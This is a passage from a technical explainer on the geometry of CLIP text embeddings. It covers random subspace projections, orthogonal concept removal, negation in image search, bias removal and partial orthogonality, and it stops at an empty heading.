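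$A$ is positive, and neither $A$ nor $B$ depends on $\theta$. By the rotation argument, they have the same distribution for every pair. Since the cotangent rises as an angle shrinks, a pair that starts closer together also ends up closer together for the same $A$ and $B$. The average cosine, the median, the chance of exceeding 0.9 and the expected maximum over 100 draws therefore all rank the candidates in their original order.

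The average cosine across random subspaces is not exactly the original cosine. *Exploiting Low-Dimensional Manifold of Features for Few-Shot Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) states that random projection preserves the mean cosine exactly, but its derivation divides one expected value by others, which does not give the expected value of the ratio. In a one-dimensional subspace, where every cosine is 1 or -1, an original cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.59 on average and 0.70 becomes 0.49. At $k=32$ the averages are about 0.795 and 0.694, a negligible change from the originals. In both cases, the pair with the higher original cosine also has the higher average.

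Taking each word's maximum cosine across draws is worse than averaging. After 100 draws at $k=32$, the expected maxima for original cosines of 0.80 and 0.70 are about 0.92 and 0.87, so the gap is halved. The maximum also varies more than the average because it depends on a single draw.

Drawing subspaces uniformly at random also doesn't remove the mean that all embeddings share, because a random subspace keeps, on average, the same fraction of the mean's squared length as of any other vector's. The mean cosine similarity of 0.51 between unrelated captions, which follows from Levi and Gilboa's measurements, therefore stays close to 0.51 inside the subspaces. If a researcher subtracts the shared mean first, averaging over the subspaces gives the centred ranking instead.

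### How much a single draw varies

One draw can still differ a lot from the average. Tadić and colleagues prove that for large $k$ the projected cosine approximately follows a normal distribution around the original cosine $c$, with standard deviation

$$\frac{1-c^2}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

For $k=32$, the standard deviation of the error is 0.36/5.66 ≈ 0.064 at a cosine of 0.80 and 0.51/5.66 ≈ 0.090 at 0.70. If the two errors were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of √(0.064² + 0.090²) ≈ 0.110. The original gap of 0.10 is smaller than this, so the weaker candidate would rank above the stronger in about 18 per cent of draws.

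The errors are not fully independent, because both cosines involve the same query. If the two candidates share only what each has in common with the query, their cosine with each other is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The correlation between the errors is then half of that, 0.28, and the two candidates swap order in about one draw in seven.

Tadić and colleagues use the random vectors without making them orthonormal. Step 3 shrinks the spread by a further factor of about $\sqrt{1-k/d}$, which has to reach zero when the subspace fills the whole space. At $k=32$ this is a reduction of 3 per cent, but for larger subspaces it matters more. For $d=512$ and independent errors:

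| $k$ | Spread at 0.80 | Spread at 0.70 | Draws with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.126 | 0.179 | 32% |
| 32 | 0.062 | 0.087 | 17% |
| 128 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 2% |
| 256 | 0.016 | 0.023 | about 1 in 7,000 |

In a random subspace, all words with the same original cosine to "coffee" are equally likely to get a given score, so seeing "mug" jump to the top of the list for "coffee" is no reason to look for a meaning in that subspace. Searching many draws for the most striking list makes such chance results more likely, as discussed under "Telling related concepts from chance matches".

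### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma and the choice of k

Random projections are popular because they change so little. A result of William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss guarantees that a set of points can move to a space of far fewer dimensions with nearly all its geometry intact. In the version given in *Understanding Word Embeddings (2)*, a blog post, there is a linear map $f$ from the original space to $k$ dimensions such that

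$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert a-b\rVert^2\le\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\lVert a-b\rVert^2$$

for every pair $a,b$ among $n$ points, as long as $k\ge 4\ln n/\varepsilon^2$. Other versions have larger constants. The number of original dimensions does not appear in the condition, and the number of points enters only through its logarithm. The standard proof uses a random projection, with all lengths multiplied by $\sqrt{d/k}$ to make up for the dimensions that are gone, and shows that it usually works.

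The lemma is most useful for data with very many dimensions, and a CLIP embedding has only 512. For a vocabulary of 5,000 words, $4\ln n$ is about 34, so keeping every squared distance within 10 per cent requires $k\ge$ 3,407. Allowing an error of 30 per cent reduces this to 379 dimensions, and allowing 50 per cent reduces it to 137. At $k=32$, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 1, so the lemma gives no useful guarantee. The corresponding bound for cosines from Tadić and colleagues is stricter still, requiring about 35,500 dimensions to keep every cosine among 5,000 words within 0.05 with 95 per cent probability.

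These are worst-case guarantees for all 12.5 million pairs at once, and most errors are much smaller. A search for the neighbours of one word needs only 5,000 of those pairs, and a few errors among them do little harm. The normal approximation is therefore a better guide for choosing $k$ than the lemma.

The choice of $k$ depends on the goal. A large $k$ suits someone who wants to save memory and keep the same neighbours. Finding new neighbours requires draws that disagree with the full ranking, so $k$ has to be small enough for the random spread to match the gaps between candidates. For the candidates at 0.80 and 0.70, this happens at a $k$ of about 40. But the disagreement comes from the random errors, so no choice of $k$ makes it more informative about the pair.

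### Counting first places

Counting how often a word comes first gives a different kind of result, because the count depends on the other candidates as well as on the query. The rotation argument still applies, but in a weaker form, because the count depends on all the pairwise cosines, including those between candidates. Average ranks also depend on the other candidates, though usually less strongly.

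Suppose a query has twelve almost identical near-synonyms, each with a cosine of 0.80, and one other candidate with a cosine of 0.70. The near-synonyms' projected cosines rise and fall together. If the other candidate's projection errors are independent of theirs, it ranks first in 18 per cent of draws at $k=32$. The twelve near-synonyms share the remaining 82 per cent, or about 7 per cent each. The other candidate therefore ranks first more often than any of them, although it ranks thirteenth by cosine.

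In a list such as the one for "dog", rephrasings like "family dog" and "pet dog" fill the top places. Uniform draws could improve on such a list only by splitting the vote among the rephrasings, which helps a word with no close rivals.

The effect is fragile, however. If the near-synonyms differ slightly, each has its own luck, and the lone candidate has to beat the luckiest of the twelve. The following shares come from a normal approximation at $k=32$ and $d=512$, with a cosine of 0.56 between the lone candidate and each near-synonym:

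| Near-synonyms | Cosine with each other | First places for the lone candidate | First places for each near-synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | almost 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 12 | 0.98 | 8% | 8% |
| 12 | 0.95 | 5% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.95 | 3% | 2% |

The lone candidate's advantage is gone at a mutual cosine of 0.98 and has reversed at 0.95. With 50 near-synonyms instead of 12, the lone candidate is ahead again because the remaining votes split more ways. The count therefore depends on how many rephrasings the vocabulary contains. Adding more rephrasings can move an unrelated word up the list relative to each of them, even if the model stays the same.

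The count also needs many draws. With 100 draws, the difference between shares of 14 and 7 per cent has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 draws, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

A large vocabulary adds another source of noise. Unrelated captions have raw cosines of around 0.5 because of the shared mean, and at $k=32$ these vary by about 0.13 from draw to draw. Among 5,000 unrelated words, the highest cosine in a typical draw would be about 0.8, high enough that an unrelated word could rank above the real near-synonyms. This word would be different in almost every draw, so no single unrelated word would rank first often over thousands of draws, but a short run could produce a list full of unrelated words.

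Random numbers are not needed to get this benefit, because the outcome depends only on the table of cosines. A program can go down the ordinary ranking and skip every word whose cosine with a word already chosen exceeds some limit. This also reduces the number of rephrasings, gives the same list each time, and lets anyone see why a word is missing.

### Subsets of the embedding's own coordinates

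Coordinate draws also average to the ordinary dot product, since each entry has the same chance $k/d$ of being in the subset. But the rotation argument no longer applies, because the result now depends on the axes of the space, so two candidates with the same full cosine can behave differently.

Suppose the query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the candidates are (1, 1, 1, -1) and (2, 2, -1, 0), which both have a cosine of 0.5 with the query. There are six ways to keep two of the four coordinates. For (1, 1, 1, -1), three of them give a cosine of 1 and three give 0, so the average is 0.50. For (2, 2, -1, 0), the six cosines are 1, 0.71, 0.71, 0.32, 0.32 and -0.71, so the average is 0.39. Averaging over random coordinate subsets would therefore rank the first candidate higher, while averaging over uniformly random subspaces would rank the two equally.

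How far the cosine in part of the coordinates can differ from the full cosine is the subject of Xiao (2024), in *Does Subspace Cosine Similarity Imply High-Dimensional Cosine Similarity?* Split both vectors into the same two blocks of coordinates, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the cosines within the blocks. Then

$$\gamma\min(c_1,c_2)\le\cos(u,v)\le\gamma\max(c_1,c_2),$$

where $\gamma$ is the cosine between the pair of block lengths of $u$ and the pair of block lengths of $v$. If both vectors have their length divided between the blocks in the same proportion, $\gamma$ is 1 and the full cosine lies between the two block cosines. Xiao also gives a simpler upper bound without $\gamma$, but that one fails when both block cosines are negative.

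A high cosine in one block is therefore a reason to look at a pair, but a low one does not rule the pair out. Xiao checked the bounds on 5,000 random pairs of 1,024-dimensional vectors, split into blocks of 743 and 281 coordinates. The average cosine was 0.750, between average bounds of 0.741 and 0.759. Bounds this close are expected for random vectors, because their coordinates are statistically alike. The average cosine was high because every entry was positive, which gave the vectors a large shared mean. Xiao also notes that the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma does not cover selecting coordinates, because it guarantees that a suitable linear map exists, not a suitable subset of axes.

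CLIP's training loss gives no reason to expect individual coordinates to relate to meaning, since applying the same rotation to both encoders' outputs leaves every cosine unchanged. The architecture or the optimiser could still favour some axes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao et al.) proposes a statistical test for structure in the embeddings that a rotation would destroy. Uniform draws cannot detect such structure, because they depend only on cosines. Coordinate draws might, though rotation-sensitive structure need not line up with single coordinates.

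Unusual coordinates can also distort the comparison. Levi and Gilboa needed only two of the 512 coordinates to tell images from captions, which suggests that a few coordinates have large offsets shared by all captions. If so, all words look similar whenever the subset includes one of these coordinates. At $k=32$, each of them appears in one draw out of 16 on average. Subtracting the mean first removes the shared offsets.

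### Spans of randomly chosen words

Concept draws are the only kind whose average clearly differs from the cosine ranking even for dot products. Word embeddings are spread unevenly across directions, so their spans contain some directions, especially that of the shared mean, much more often than others.

*When Text and Images Don't Mix* calls the crowding of text embeddings the text clustering effect. On a two-dimensional map of CLIP's space, the names of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 image dataset are almost at the same point, while the photographs spread out by class. The paper finds the same effect in BLIP, another text-image model.

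A rough calculation shows how quickly random words capture the mean. Write each word as $m+a_i$ and assume that the deviations $a_i$ are at right angles to $m$ and to each other and all have length $s$. The vector in the span of $k$ words that comes closest to $m$ is then a multiple of their average, and the fraction of the mean's squared length that remains outside the span is

$$\frac{1}{1+k\lVert m\rVert^2/s^2}.$$

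Levi and Gilboa found a ratio of $\lVert m\rVert/s=1.03$ for captions. At that ratio, a subspace spanned by ten words leaves out 9 per cent of the mean, and one spanned by 32 words leaves out 3 per cent. A subspace spanned by 32 uniformly drawn directions leaves out 94 per cent.

Results therefore depend heavily on whether a researcher uses the span or the residual. Inside the span of 32 random words, nearly all of the mean survives but perhaps only a sixteenth of what distinguishes one word from another. If the deviations were spread evenly over the space, the average cosine between unrelated words would rise from 0.51 to about 0.94 in the span and fall to about 0.03 in the residual. Real deviations favour some directions, which a span of words captures more often, so 0.94 is probably too high, but the contrast between the span and the residual would remain.

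The residual version therefore works as a crude form of mean-centring, and on average it also resembles whitening. Let $S$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the vocabulary. For a large vocabulary, a standard approximation from random matrix theory gives

$$\mathbb{E}[I-P]\approx(I+\gamma S)^{-1},$$

with the number $\gamma$ (unrelated to the one in the bound on block cosines) chosen so that the diagonal entries of the right-hand side sum to $d-k$. Directions in which the words have large components nearly always fall inside the span, so the residual weakens them most. Up to a constant factor, this is the matrix one gets by adding a constant to the diagonal of $S$ and inverting, as in whitening with the usual precaution. The main difference is that $S$ includes the mean, while the covariance matrix does not.

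Averaging residual dot products over hundreds of concept draws thus approximates a quantity that can be computed with one matrix inversion. The choice of words still matters because it determines $S$. Words drawn from a list of animals would mostly remove distinctions between animals, while those from a general dictionary would remove broader ones.

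## Removing a concept and searching again

Instead of leaving the choice of directions to chance, a researcher can pick the concept that dominates a list of neighbours, take it out of the query and search again. If "coffee" returns mostly other drinks, removing "beer" may bring up mugs and breakfast tables. The operation is the orthogonalisation described under "Projection and residual", and the search takes four steps:

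1. Embed the query and the concept to remove, mean-centre both vectors and scale them to length 1. Call the results $q$ and $a$.
2. Replace the query by its residual, $r=q-c_{qa}\,a$, where $c_{qa}$ is the cosine of $q$ and $a$.
3. Divide $r$ by its length, $\sqrt{1-c_{qa}^2}$.
4. Rank the vocabulary by cosine with the result.

Step 3 divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. That number measures how much of the query is left. At $c_{qa}=0.85$ the residual has 0.53 of the original length, and at 0.95 it has 0.31.

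### Three ways to remove a concept

The steps above change only the query. A researcher can also replace each candidate $b$ by its own residual, $b-c_{ab}\,a$, and compare what is left of both. The similarity is then

$$\frac{c_{qb}-c_{qa}c_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1-c_{qa}^2)(1-c_{ab}^2)}},$$

which is also the formula for partial correlation in statistics. It needs only the three original cosines, so a program with a table of cosines can compute it without touching the vectors. Removal from the query alone gives the same expression without the factor $1-c_{ab}^2$.

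Plain subtraction is a third option. The vector $q-\lambda a$ gives candidate $b$ the score $c_{qb}-\lambda c_{ab}$. Setting $\lambda=c_{qa}$ reproduces the projection. With a larger $\lambda$, the new query points away from $a$, which lowers the scores of candidates that resemble $a$.

Suppose that $c_{qa}=0.85$. The table compares a near-synonym of the removed concept, a candidate with its own link to the query, and an unrelated word at the average cosine of 0.51. The vectors are not mean-centred.

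| Candidate | $c_{qb}$ | $c_{ab}$ | Removed from query | Removed from both | $q-a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym of $a$ | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.15 | -0.18 |
| Separate link to $q$ | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Unrelated word | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

All three methods reverse the order of the first two candidates. The near-synonym's cosine of 0.80 was close to the value expected from its similarity to $a$ (0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765), so little of it remains after $a$ is removed.

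The first two methods can rank candidates differently when one is very close to $a$. For example, one candidate might have $c_{qb}=0.87$ and $c_{ab}=0.95$, and another $c_{qb}=0.62$ and $c_{ab}=0.60$. Removing $a$ from the query alone gives them scores of 0.12 and 0.21, but removing it from both the query and the candidates gives 0.38 and 0.26. Only 0.31 of the first candidate's length is left after removal, and rescaling magnifies everything in that remainder, including quirks of wording. Removing $a$ from the query alone is therefore safer for someone who wants $a$ and its synonyms off the list. Someone who wants to know whether two words have anything in common apart from $a$ is better served by removing it from both.

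Plain subtraction is still used for text search. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) extract a short query for whatever the user wants to exclude and subtract its similarity to each document from that document's score. They tested four embedding models on a benchmark of such requests and found a trade-off between retrieving wanted documents and keeping out unwanted ones.

The unrelated word's score in the table shows why centring comes first. Without it, the unrelated word ends up above the near-synonym, because a cosine of 0 with the removed concept is far below the 0.51 that any two words have on average. Removing a concept that has nothing to do with the query does damage too. Write $q=m+q'$ and $a=m+a'$, where $m$ is the shared mean. Then

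$$q-0.51\,a=0.49\,m+q'-0.51\,a',$$

so the new query points away from the specific meaning of $a$, although $q$ contained none of it. After centring, an unrelated concept has a cosine of about 0 with the query, and removing it changes almost nothing.

### Widdows's orthogonal negation

The method comes from document search, where people wanted to exclude a meaning. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) gives the example "web NOT internet", a query from someone interested in spiders. Most search engines ran the query and then deleted documents that contained the string "internet", so a page about browsers would stay if it didn't contain that word. Widdows instead made the query vector orthogonal to the vector for "internet" before searching.

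This works because a word's vector mixes its senses. In an example from *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (Widdows, Kitto and Cohen, 2021), the vector for "suit" is the sum of a lawsuit part and a garment part, and projecting out "lawsuit" leaves mostly the garment part. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) uses "rock NOT music" to get the geological sense. The projection also weakens words near the excluded one. Widdows and colleagues report that it reduced occurrences of the excluded terms' synonyms and neighbours by up to 76 per cent compared with deleting by string. That figure is the best case and does not measure how much wanted material survived.

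The idea of treating "not $a$" as everything at right angles to $a$ comes from the logic that Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann devised for quantum mechanics in 1936. The search itself does not involve quantum mechanics, and Widdows and colleagues suggest that "vector logic" might be a better name than "quantum logic".

In *Orthogonal negation for document re-ranking*, Basile, Caputo and Semeraro apply orthogonal negation to documents known to be irrelevant. Widdows and colleagues cite a relative gain in average precision of up to 10.8 per cent when the query was the average of five relevant documents, made orthogonal to one irrelevant document. With 40 relevant and 40 irrelevant documents, the gain was 66.46 per cent. Much of this larger gain may come from the 35 additional relevant documents, which would help even without removal.

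### The two meanings of "barde"

In French, *le barde* is a poet-singer and *la barde* is a slice of bacon that cooks wrap around meat. Delpech and Ploux (2017) tried to separate the two nouns in *Random vector generation of a semantic space*. They built 2,500-dimensional vectors for 54,685 terms from a dictionary of synonyms. They gave each term a random vector, gave each group of mutual synonyms the sum of its members' random vectors, and computed each term's final vector as the weighted sum of its groups' vectors. The two nouns shared one vector, so "tranche de lard" (slice of bacon) came third on a list otherwise full of words for poets and singers.

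Delpech and Ploux then orthogonalised "barde" against "tranche de lard":

| Term | Meaning | Cosine before | Cosine after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aède | ancient Greek bard | 0.839 | 0.744 | 2 | 1 |
| tranche de lard | slice of bacon | 0.717 | 0 | 3 | not in first 100 |
| chantre | cantor, poet | 0.625 | 0.634 | 4 | 3 |
| poète | poet | 0.533 | 0.629 | 5 | 5 |
| scalde | Norse bard | 0.450 | 0.634 | 10 | 4 |
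| lamelle | thin slice | 0.315 | 0.215 | 15 | 42 |
| panne | pork fat | 0.216 | 0.224 | 38 | 39 |
| harnais | harness | 0.148 | 0.162 | 43 | 61 |

Bacon was removed only from the query vector. This shows in the score of "barde" itself, which is still on the list but has a cosine of only 0.697 with the modified query. This matches the formula, which gives $\sqrt{1-0.717^2}=0.697$.

Dividing by 0.697 raises the score of a term unrelated to bacon by a factor of 1.43, and "scalde" gets nearly the full increase. The score for "aède" falls, even though an aède is a kind of poet. Its cosine with "tranche de lard", calculated from the two scores, is about 0.45. This is probably because both terms are listed as synonyms of "barde", so each includes the random vector for "barde". Removing "tranche de lard" therefore also removed some of what the terms for poets had in common.

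The phrase "tranche de lard" is gone, but "panne" and "lamelle" remain, and "panne" scores slightly higher than before. Delpech and Ploux write that the disturbance from "tranche de lard" is completely gone, but a single phrase covers only part of a sense. "Harnais" belongs to a third sense of the word, a horse's armour, which this removal did not target. The example is also easy, because poets and bacon have hardly anything in common, whereas the meanings someone wants to separate in CLIP often overlap.

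### Removing one neighbour after another

After removing one concept, a researcher can remove the top neighbour from the new list and search again. Repeating this produces a sequence of words in which each adds something the earlier ones do not cover.

The first step alone removes most rephrasings. In the list for "dog" from Xue and colleagues, "family dog" and "pet dog" both have a cosine of 0.92 with the query. If the two phrases have a cosine of 0.97 with each other (an assumed value), removing "family dog" from the query lowers the query's cosine with "pet dog" to 0.07.

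From the second step on, the order of operations matters. Subtracting the second word's projection can bring back a component along the first. In the three-dimensional example from the first section, removing beer from coffee leaves (2, 10, -7)/27. Subtracting this vector's projection onto mug gives (10, 74, -79)/243, whose cosine with beer is -0.20, not 0. The remedy is to make the removed words orthonormal, in the same way as the random directions in the previous section (the Gram-Schmidt procedure). If $e_k$ is the vector that this produces from the $k$-th removed word, the residual after $k$ removals is

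$$r_k=r_{k-1}-(e_k\cdot r_{k-1})\,e_k,$$

starting from $r_0=q$, and it is at right angles to all $k$ words. Removing a fixed set of words gives the same final residual in any order. (Such a set can also serve to test whether two words are independent of each other, as described under "Which concepts account for a word: partial orthogonality".)

After enough removals, the residual is mostly noise. Delpech and Ploux state that noise is the only limit on the number of terms one can subtract, but one can reach that limit quickly. If every removal takes out a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the current residual, each leaves 80 per cent of the length, and five leave 33 per cent. Suppose the original query, of length 1, had an error of length 0.2, caused by its wording or by the rarity of the word, and that none of the removals affected this error. The error's share of the squared length then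 rises from 4 per cent at the start to 37 per cent after five removals.

Some similarity also arises by chance. Among 5,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.16. If the best remaining word scores no higher than that, its top rank is not evidence that it is related. The chance level is higher for real embeddings, which favour some directions. In the French space, the same calculation gives a best chance match of about 0.085, and the original list for "barde" already contained "avarice" (greed) and "passivité" (passivity) near that level.

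### Negation in image search

The most detailed tests of concept removal in text-image embeddings use queries such as "a car but no traffic light". CLIP tends to return cars with traffic lights, because both terms move the query's embedding towards such images. In 2026, Aggarwal, More and colleagues proposed projecting the unwanted concept out of the query's embedding, which is Widdows's method applied to CLIP.

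Projection helps, but *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it only makes the search ignore traffic lights, when the search should penalise them. In the paper's simplified model, each concept has its own axis, and an image has a positive component along the axis of each concept it shows. If two images differ only in that one shows a traffic light, their scores differ by that image's traffic-light component times the query's. Projection sets the query's component to 0, so the images tie.

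To test this, they assembled small collections in which every image shows the wanted object and some also show the unwanted one. A score of 100 means all the correct images come first. With the largest SigLIP 2 encoder they tested, the plain query scored 61.5 and projection scored 78.6. Adding a separate penalty for each image raised the score to 87.1. With one wanted object, this penalty depends on whether the image is closer to "traffic light" than to "car". In an ordinary collection of photographs, where few images contain both objects, the penalty improved recall by only 1.3 points over projection alone.

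Kim and colleagues conclude that no single query vector can reject a concept, which goes further than their evidence. Exact projection produces the tie because it leaves the query with no component along the unwanted concept. The method of Aggarwal and colleagues has an adjustable strength, and any strength above a full projection gives the query a negative component along that concept.

Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, arrive at such a negative component by thinking in regions. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the wanted phrase and $e_n$ that of the unwanted one. Around each they draw a cap, the set of directions whose cosine with it is at least some threshold $t$. "A but not N" then corresponds to the part of the first cap that lies outside the second. To score images, they use the middle of that region,

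$$\hat d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_a-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_n,$$

where $\alpha=\arccos t$ is the radius of the caps and $\theta$ is the angle between $e_a$ and $e_n$.

This is still one vector, although Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that no single vector can represent a negation. Their proof requires an unlimited supply of images at nearly right angles to each other, but unrelated images in CLIP have cosines of around 0.5. In effect, the formula turns $e_a$ away from $e_n$ by the angle $\alpha-\theta/2$. For "dog but not cat", with the cosine of 0.912 reported by Xue and colleagues and $t=0.93$, the turn is 9.5 degrees, and the result still has a cosine of 0.83 with "cat". Full orthogonalisation would turn the vector by 66 degrees.

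The small turn produces large gains. In one test, the model chooses which of four captions fits an image, and some of the captions contain a negation. CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy rose from 39.2 to 66.3 per cent on COCO photographs and from 37.9 to 81.1 per cent on the VOC2007 collection. When CLIP searched COCO with negated queries, the share of queries with a correct image in the top five rose from 47.9 to 55.1 per cent, about the same as for queries without a negation (54.8). An image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder included the wanted object and left out the unwanted one for 59.7 per cent of prompts, up from 27.3.

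A model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on negated captions benefited less. Its average accuracy on the COCO captions rose from 56.5 to 68.8 per cent, but its accuracy on captions that affirm one object and negate another fell from 60.1 to 53.6 per cent.

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues tuned the threshold for each dataset and always found the best value between 0.90 and 0.95. Accuracy varied by at most 3.1 points within that range. The formula works correctly only when the caps overlap, which at $t=0.93$ requires a cosine above 0.73 between the two phrases. At lower cosines, it turns the query slightly towards the unwanted concept when it should leave the query unchanged.

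In one demonstration, which comes close to a search for related concepts, they searched for images that are "not a photo of a mountain" and varied the threshold. Thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95 returned images of things related to mountains, such as sky. Higher thresholds returned mountains again, and lower ones returned images unrelated to mountains. Partly removing a concept may therefore work better than removing it completely for finding related concepts. However, ranking images for a negated request is a different task from listing related words, and none of these experiments measured how well the method lists related words.

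Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2025), in *Native Logical and Hierarchical Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, extend the idea of regions by training a model to represent every concept as a subspace, with more dimensions for broad concepts than for narrow ones. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace for "man on a boat", then $I-P$ is the projection for its negation. An ordinary embedding gives each concept only a single line, so in 512 dimensions "not a dog" and "not an animal" each cover 511 dimensions, even though "not a dog" applies to far more things. Learned subspaces can represent that difference, but CLIP does not provide them.

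### Side effects on other concepts

The main objection to projection comes from research on bias. Several methods for making CLIP fairer project out a concept such as gender, so that a search for "a photo of a nurse" does not favour women. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, show that this can strengthen other biases. They define the bias of a query $v$ between two groups as the difference of two cosines,

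$$\mathrm{bias}(v,d_1,d_2)=\cos(v,d_1)-\cos(v,d_2).$$

Suppose that $P$ projects onto the subspace of the removed concept and that $d_1$ and $d_2$ are at right angles to it. Removal leaves the dot products with $d_1$ and $d_2$ unchanged but shortens the query, so

$$\mathrm{bias}(v-Pv,d_1,d_2)=\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert v-Pv\rVert}\,\mathrm{bias}(v,d_1,d_2).$$

If the query had a cosine of 0.85 with a single removed concept, every such bias grows by a factor of 1.9. When the concepts are not at right angles, a second term can increase the bias further or reduce it.

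This factor alone cannot reorder a list, since it applies equally to every candidate. The order changes because the removed concept no longer contributes to the scores, so other differences between the candidates determine the ranking. In a search for related concepts, that is the purpose of the removal, but the user cannot control which differences these are. For example, removing the background from a query about dogs may produce a list sorted by breed.

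Gerych and colleagues propose a rotation as an alternative, which they call WRING. It puts back a vector of the same length as the removed part:

$$v_{\text{WRING}}=v-Pv+\lVert Pv\rVert\,w,$$

where $w$ has length 1, lies in the removed subspace and has the same cosine with every group in it. Suppose a query has the coordinates (0.6, 0, 0.8) on axes for indoors, outdoors and labrador. Projecting out both backgrounds leaves (0, 0, 0.8), and after rescaling, the cosine with labrador has gone from 0.8 to 1. WRING produces (0.42, 0.42, 0.8), which is equally close to both backgrounds and still has a cosine of 0.8 with labrador.

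They tested this on photographs of people, dogs and clothes, using queries such as "attractive" or "guarding". For each query they measured how far the share of a group among the top results departed from its share in the whole collection. They then removed one concept, such as gender, and checked what happened to another, such as race. The following results are for directions computed by averaging photographs of each group:

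| Model | Removed concept: bias before | After projection | After WRING | Other concept: change with projection | Change with WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8% | -1.5% |
| ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

Both methods reduced the targeted bias by about the same amount, but only projection raised the other bias substantially. That increase varied widely, and for the two smaller figures in the projection column, the reported spread was about as large as the average or larger.

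A word search would use directions computed from text. Projecting out these directions changed the other bias by less than 1 per cent in all three models. But it also hardly reduced the targeted bias, and increased it in two models, so the side effect may be small only because the text directions missed the concept.

The better results may not be due entirely to the rotation. With two groups, $w$ points midway between their averages, so WRING keeps what the groups have in common, which for photographs includes the large shared mean. Projection removes both averages, including this common part. Subtracting only the difference between the two groups would also keep the common part, but Gerych and colleagues did not include that variant in their comparison.

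WRING also cannot replace projection when there is only one concept to remove. The subspace is then a single line, so $w$ must lie along it, and WRING leaves a query with a positive cosine to the concept unchanged. If the two groups were beer and wine, WRING would make coffee equally close to both, but it would not remove the concept of drinks from the query.

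## Which concepts account for a word: partial orthogonality

Neighbours can be removed one after another until the removed words account for everything the query shares with the rest of the vocabulary. In *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023) looked for such sets of words in CLIP's text embeddings.

The main example is "eggplant". It resembles "tomato" more than "ennui", but apart from both being vegetables, an eggplant and a tomato have little in common. Apart from being a vegetable and purple, an eggplant should have little in common with anything. The embeddings fit this intuition, since after projecting out "purple" and "vegetable", the residual of "eggplant" had a low average cosine with the residuals of random test words, lower than with the other sets compared. For "zebra", the best set was "striped" and "animal".

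### Conditional independence for vectors

In statistics, two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one does not help to predict the other. For example, clouds make umbrellas more likely, but only because they bring rain. For someone who already knows whether it is raining, seeing clouds does not help to predict umbrellas.

Partial orthogonality is the counterpart for vectors. Let $M$ be a set of vectors, and let $r_u$ and $r_v$ be the residuals of $u$ and $v$ after projection onto the span of $M$. Then $u$ and $v$ are partially orthogonal given $M$ if

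$$r_u\cdot r_v=0.$$

If $M$ contains a single concept $a$ and all vectors have length 1, $u$ and $v$ are partially orthogonal given $M$ when the cosine between them equals the product of their cosines with $a$. For example, two words with cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 to "vegetable" are partially orthogonal given "vegetable" if the cosine between them is 0.56.

For random variables, the same definition gives zero partial correlation, which is equivalent to conditional independence if the variables follow a joint normal distribution. But the 512 entries of an embedding are not repeated measurements of a word, so for CLIP the link to conditional independence is only an analogy. Jiang and colleagues base the analogy on axioms that partial orthogonality and conditional independence share. For example, both relations are symmetric, and under both, a word that is independent of a group is also independent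 of each member.

A residual at right angles to two others is also at right angles to every linear combination of them, but a random variable can be independent of two others separately and still depend on them together. For example, whether two fair coin flips match is independent of each flip, but the two flips together determine it. Partial orthogonality cannot represent this kind of dependence.

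### Markov boundaries, exact and relaxed

A Markov boundary of a variable is a smallest set of other variables that makes all the rest irrelevant to it. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which this set is unique, mainly that no common cause is missing from the data. That set is also the smallest that minimises uncertainty about the variable. For an embedding, a Markov boundary is a smallest set of words given which the target is partially orthogonal to every other word in the vocabulary.

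Exact boundaries are useless for CLIP. Jiang and colleagues used 49,815 words, far more than the space has dimensions, so a target is almost certainly a weighted sum of other words' vectors. They prove that the span of any boundary must then contain the target, leaving a residual of zero. In 512 dimensions, a boundary generally needs 512 words, and almost any 512 will do. Projecting out their span reduces every word's vector to zero, so the partial orthogonality condition holds trivially.

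A word can also have more than one boundary, because words can replace each other. Suppose "violet" adds nothing once "purple" is known, and vice versa. Then "vegetable" with "purple" and "vegetable" with "violet" could both be boundaries of "eggplant". Jiang and colleagues prove that all exact boundaries of a word give the same projection of it, so they contain the same information about the word.

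They then relax the definition, on the grounds that noise and the limited number of dimensions make small cosines unreliable. A generalised Markov boundary is a minimal set $M$ for which the average cosine between residuals is zero:

$$S_M(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\frac{r_v\cdot r_u}{\lVert r_v\rVert\,\lVert r_u\rVert}=0.$$

The sum runs over the $n$ words that are neither the target $v$ nor members of $M$. Positive and negative cosines can now cancel, so the target may still be related to individual words.

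### The search algorithm

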